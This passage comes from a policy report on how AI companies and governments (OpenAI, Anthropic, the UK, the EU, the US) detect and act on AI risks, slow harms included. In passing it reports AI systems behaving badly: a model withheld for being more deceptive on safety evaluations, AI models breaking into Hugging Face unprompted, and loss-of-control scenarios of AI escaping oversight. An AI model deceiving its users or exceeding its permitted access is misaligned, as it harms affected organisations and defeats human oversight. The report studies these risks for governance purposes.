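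It is unclear how formal the gate was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that Astra did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not identify them. OpenAI has not published a pass mark for either. Jain mentioned both a bar and trade-offs, so executives may have made a judgement rather than automatically applied a rule.

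### Why slow harms have no gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what safeguards it needs. To be tracked, an ability must pose a risk that is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* confirms that the risk must meet all five criteria.

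These criteria implicitly exclude most slow harms. Job loss could easily count as severe, since OpenAI's definition includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If five million people lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion a year in total. But the losses would build up gradually and a government could make up for some of them, so job loss probably fails the last criterion. Gradual disempowerment might pass that criterion, because Kulveit and colleagues think it would be effectively irreversible. But it fails the measurement criterion, because nobody knows how to test a single model for it.

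The criteria are reasonable for deciding before launch whether to release a model. OpenAI used to track a model's ability to persuade people, one of the more social risks, but the 2025 update moved it out of the framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. If only the framework can stop a launch, the people in charge need some other way to learn about slow-moving risks.

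A gate also works best when holding back the model prevents the harm. By not releasing Astra, OpenAI could be sure that Astra wouldn't deceive its customers. If it had held the model back to protect office jobs, employers could have bought a similar one from a competitor, so the decision might have delayed the job losses by a few months at best.

| Slow risk | Something a company could measure | Would one company's restraint help much? |
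| --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | Which tasks customers hand over completely to AI | Only briefly, if competitors have similar models |
| Dependence on AI | How heavy users' habits and friendships change | Yes, for its own users |
| Concentration of power | Its share of AI use and computing power | Partly, if it is one of the largest companies |
| Gradual loss of human influence | How many important decisions customers leave to AI without review | Very little |

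Emotional dependence is the exception, because the company has the data, controls the product and can reduce the harm to its own customers whatever its competitors do. It would therefore be a sensible place to try a gate for a slow harm.

Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users every month and asks whether they have seen less of their friends since they began using its product. It commits in advance to changing the product within 90 days if more than 1% say yes for three months in a row. With 100 million users, 1% is a million people. If the true figure were 1%, the company would usually get a result between about 0.8% and 1.2%, so it could detect a rise to 1.5% quite reliably.

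The survey couldn't show that the product made people lonelier, since lonely people may use it more. But the company could give a randomly chosen group of users a version that encouraged them to take breaks, then compare them with other users after six months. Outside researchers can rarely run that experiment without the company's help, which is a good argument for having some of them work inside the company.

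### A route to the board

A unit that studies slow risks could report to a committee of the board as well as to an executive. The executive needs the unit's work to make daily decisions, but may have to ignore it to earn a bonus or meet a launch date. Twice a year, the unit would bring the committee a short list of risks, each with an owner, an indicator and a proposed response. If the owner rejected the proposal, the minutes would record the reason.

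Jonas Schuett proposed a related change for AI companies in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He draws on the three lines model, which is common in other industries. The teams that build and run the products manage their own risks, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

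Schuett argues that auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and offer staff somewhere to take concerns. He also warns that auditors would slow things down, that senior managers could win them over, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. There may be few people who know both auditing and advanced AI.

An audit team could not replace a foresight unit. Auditors can check whether managers answered a warning about dependence, but they wouldn't normally discover that dependence was growing. Keeping the roles apart would also stop the foresight unit from judging its own influence, which many public units do. For example, an auditor at Anthropic could check whether each of the Institute's findings from a year earlier had reached somebody who could act on it.

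None of this would change how much a company gains from selling its product. A board that represents shareholders may read a clear warning about job losses and keep selling the product for the same reasons as the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees have a broader duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit, so a formal route for sending them warnings might achieve more than one to an ordinary board, though that would depend on what the trustees were prepared to insist on.

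### Inside or outside the company?

Brundage and Achiam both left OpenAI believing they could do useful work from outside. Outside organisations can combine data from several companies, which is essential for risks that no single company causes. Their staff don't lose their jobs when a finding hurts sales, though organisations that take money from AI companies face a weaker form of this pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

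Without access, though, outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic itself says that data from one company is incomplete. It wants governments to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how people use their systems and the effects on workers, and to create a small unit to track those effects. For job loss and the concentration of power, it seems right that companies should supply the figures and somebody with no product to sell should interpret them and decide when they have become alarming.

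Companies currently disclose very little that would help outsiders judge their internal teams. OpenAI hasn't said what advice Mission Alignment or the chief futurist gave, or whether anyone took it. Anthropic publishes its Institute's questions and much of its research, but not a list of the Institute's recommendations to the company and the replies. Outsiders also don't know how much computing power the Institute has asked for and been refused, or whether executives have ever delayed a finding. The trustees already get regular briefings and could ask for the list of recommendations and replies, even if the company kept the most sensitive entries private.

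## What have governments set up or been advised to set up for AI?

Unlike companies, governments can make AI rules that bind every developer, and they don't lose customers by acting on a warning, though they may put off investors. Their work on AI involves three jobs that people often confuse. Testing means finding out what current models can do. Watching means following slower changes in society, such as fewer junior jobs or more people relying on chatbots for company. Deciding means choosing a response, which takes legal authority or money.

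### Who does what in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute is mainly a testing body, concentrating on dangers such as hacking, misuse of scientific knowledge, other crimes, and systems that act without proper human oversight. It also does a little monitoring. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it surveyed British adults and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or companionship. This is useful information about a slow-moving risk, but one survey can't show whether dependence on AI is growing.

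The Institute has no legal power to stop a model's release or to demand a model for testing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that by October 2026 the Institute "once again" had access to major American models before release, which implies it had lost that access for a time.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued for bodies like the Institute by comparing them to the factory inspectorate. He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it created the inspectorate in 1833. The comparison is a good one, but the Institute lacks the legal right of entry that the first four inspectors had, so its staff depend on the developers' cooperation.

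The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, did some monitoring through its 2026 technology horizon scan. A financial regulator wouldn't be expected to track loneliness or exam results, but unlike most foresight units, it can change the rules for the firms it regulates, so it can act on a warning without going through another department. As with the insurers' lists of emerging risks, evidence that it had acted would be a new rule or a demand to firms that the Authority could trace to the scan.

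The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, describes possible emergencies so that businesses, charities and local planners can prepare for them. It does none of the three jobs. A water company can learn from it that a cyber attack might cut off supplies, but not how a particular AI model behaves or how AI is changing the labour market. The government covers AI's slower effects in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

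### From the risk register to the Cabinet

In February 2026 two departments received parliamentary questions about loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Asked whether the next register would include it, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that officials kept the register's scenarios under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. Asked how departments were coordinating their preparations, Narayan (2026), then a junior technology minister, said in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously, and pointed to the Institute's research.

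The July register added seven risks. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*, they include cyber attacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure, and interference in elections and other democratic processes. Ministers said AI was making such attacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out. Both this article and Defence Online (2026) describe AI as a tool that makes human attackers more dangerous, not as something that might act against its developers' wishes.

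That is a reasonable way to treat most of AI's social effects, which have no start date, but it works less well for loss of control. In the month the register came out, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The register is meant for discrete events like this one, which had a start and an end.

In October the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's three main intelligence agencies, briefed the Cabinet on threats to the country. *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of a report in The Times, says Ken McCallum of MI5 told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments did too little about warning signs. The briefing was part of a roughly annual threat review, not a response to an imminent attack.

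On 12 October the British government announced measures that included extending two pilot projects, which had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Most of the other measures were preparatory. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services, and "look at" how organisations could report near misses. Officials were also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

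The next day McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre at MI5. El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report based on Politico's, says the centre will draw on several agencies, including the AI Security Institute, to separate real dangers from hype. One aim is to stop departments from giving ministers conflicting assessments. McCallum said the government, not the centre, would decide how to respond.

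The evidence that the Cabinet briefing caused the October measures is weak. The pilots had already produced results, and AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems since the summer. Ministers had also been asked, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. The government would therefore probably have announced something that autumn even without the briefing.

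### What followed

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro that the measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims, not to the companies whose systems caused the harm.

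Narayan had already explained why he was reluctant to go further. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since developers who copy protected material risk being sued but aren't banned from training models. Narayan's point about data centres is stronger, but it only counts against regulating where companies build models. Britain could still regulate which models companies sell there, as the EU does.

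On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a fuller response to a committee of MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) allows a comparison with October.

| Subject | Announced on 12 October | Prime minister's statement of 30 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI for cyber defence | Extend the two pilots | £500 million in the Budget, shared with model testing and protection for schools, hospitals and councils |
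| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Explore strengthening it against AI risks | Still not law; an amendment will promise a review of whether it should cover government services |
| Reporting of incidents | Look at how to identify and report near misses | Quick reporting by developers is an aim for an international agreement |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Work out how to respond | Not mentioned |
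| New legal duty on AI developers | None | None; Burnham asked companies to be transparent |

Polo's objection therefore still mostly holds. There are now some dates, including 9 December for a National Cyber Action Plan and November 2027 for the G20 summit in Manchester, where Burnham wants countries to agree a compact on AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which gives AI a decision owner with as much authority as anyone in British government. The £500 million is far more than most warnings in this report produced, but developers have no new obligations.

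The day before Burnham spoke to MPs, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter, which he asked it to publish. The Institute concluded, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It also told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

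The letter can't explain everything that Burnham announced, although the timing makes it look very influential. The Budget money came first, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The previous week, a cyber attack had also forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

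That seems right, and it resembles what happened with floods. The Institute had been testing models for three years, so it had a well-informed warning ready when an attack made ministers want one. The attack also influenced their response. Nearly all the new money and rules concern computer security, where damage is sudden and visible to ministers. Narayan promised in October that working people would never have to bear the cost of technological change, but none of the measures above deals with job losses or emotional dependence.

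### The EU's formal alert

The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts a legal route to a body that can act, which most foresight units lack. A scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude). The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel.

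Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's test for a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the law presumes a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

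The procedure works like this:

1. A majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means at least 31 votes, so a few worried experts can't send one on their own.
2. The panel sends its reasons and the relevant facts to the AI Office through a secure channel, with a contact at the company.
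3. The Commission informs the board of national representatives that helps to apply the Act. It may then use its powers to look into the matter, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model.
4. If the Commission takes any of these steps, the AI Office has to tell the board.

The third step is optional, because the Act's binding text, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, lets the Commission decide whether to investigate. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says instead that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". By comparison, the Dutch cabinet has to say how it is taking account of the Delta Commissioner's advice. A similar duty for the Commission, such as giving the panel a reasoned answer within 30 days, would be a very small burden.

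No alert seems to have become public. This is weak evidence about the system, because the panel could send alerts only from 2 August 2026, four months ago, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The panel could also have sent one confidentially.

Even if the Commission answers every alert, the arrangement will suit fast risks better than slow ones. In an alert, the panel has to identify a particular model and its developer, so alerts would probably not cover job losses caused by many models together, which OpenAI's release rules do not cover either. The panel could raise such a problem in its general advice to the AI Office, but that would have less formal weight than an alert.

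### A chief risk officer

*Future Proof* (2021), written by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed a chief risk officer for the British government. The centre is a think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther wanted the government to copy the three lines model, which Schuett later recommended to AI companies. The chief risk officer's team would challenge departments and look for gaps in their plans.

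They reasoned that a department is a poor judge of its own preparations, and that some extreme risks don't fit neatly into any department. The February 2026 answers about loss of control illustrate the problem. Two ministers in different departments replied, one referring to an analysis of chronic risks and the other to a research institute. A chief risk officer could have asked which department would be in charge if an AI system escaped, and whether that department had a plan.

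A chief risk officer would therefore help most with risks that no one is responsible for. The officer might also get risks more attention if given a regular place on a Cabinet committee's agenda, but would do little when one budget bears the cost of reducing a risk and another gets the savings. A minister responsible for the risk of job losses from AI may still find that retraining costs money this year and saves money for a successor, and the chief risk officer couldn't fund it. The British government later created a head of resilience, but that post promotes good practice, which is a narrower job than challenging departments.

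### AI-supported intelligence

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, called in 2026 for governments to use AI to support their strategic intelligence. Software can process far more research, news and official data than a team of 12, in any language, and can test a policy against dozens of scenarios before a minister's meeting. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing services to governments, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much technology they need, though its idea could still be good.

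This would deal with ignorance of a risk and with analysis that arrives too late. In the British pilots, AI helped to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, and officials could fix them because somebody already had the job of maintaining each system. This suggests that AI would work best where someone is already responsible for the risk. For a slow-moving risk without an owner, more warnings might only add to the competition for ministers' time. Better intelligence also wouldn't help with people like the water company's chief executive, who believed the warning but had no reason to pay.

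A team that uses AI to study AI risks also needs a way to check its work. If its software misses the same things as the systems the team is studying, human analysts may notice them, even though they read fewer documents.

### American proposals

The proposals for new foresight offices in the United States differ mainly in whom the office would serve. Some, such as the board Scoblic recommended, would put foresight close to the president. This would mainly help warnings get attention, because the president can make departments respond to them. It would not protect the board from a president who dislikes its findings, as the closures of 2025 showed.

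AI would be a hard subject for such a board now. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Donald Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. It also reports that the American government's testing body gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. More money for testing, or a Congress willing to legislate, would probably do more good in the United States than more analysis.

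The other approach is to rebuild Congress's source of advice. Members have tried more than once to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which would give lawmakers evidence from a source the president doesn't control. In principle Congress only has to fund the office again, but the office would be as exposed to budget cuts as before, and it wouldn't solve the problem of House members' short, two-year terms. Under either approach, somebody would still have to be responsible for each risk and pay for the remedy.

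### Is a yearly scan too slow?

Many of these arrangements run on an annual cycle. The Cabinet's threat review takes place about once a year, and the National Risk Register has had a new edition in each of the past two years. AI capabilities are changing faster than that, as the AI Security Institute estimated in its trends report that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months.

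If a yearly scan uses evidence that is four months old at publication, that evidence will be 16 months old when the next edition replaces it. At the Institute's rate, models can by then complete tasks four times as long as those in the scan, so a planner who relied on the scan to know what AI can't do would be badly wrong. McCallum has noticed the same problem at MI5, where he said teams that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years now see that period shrinking.

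The politics of AI can change quickly too. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An annual register published in July would have come out too early to help him respond to that increase.

But more frequent scanning helps only if the response is also quick. If a new danger appears at a random time, a yearly scan finds it after six months on average, and a monthly scan after half a month.

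| | Yearly scan | Monthly scan | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response takes 2 months, such as a security fix | 8 months | 2.5 months | 69% |
| Response takes 27 months, such as a new law | 33 months | 27.5 months | 17% |

The times are invented, but the second row is plausible. The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still not law a year later. For a danger that needs legislation, halving the response time would save 13.5 months, more than twice as much as monthly scanning would. A government could do this by drafting emergency powers in advance, or by giving a regulator limited authority to act before Parliament passes a new law.

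A yearly cycle is also less of a problem for slow social change. A monthly study of whether AI is weakening people's judgement would mostly pick up noise, and publishing every month would leave staff less time to follow the same people for several years. The unit should probably track models' abilities continuously, publish employment and usage figures every month or quarter, and review scenarios annually. It should also be able to call a meeting with the decision owner as soon as an indicator crosses an agreed threshold.
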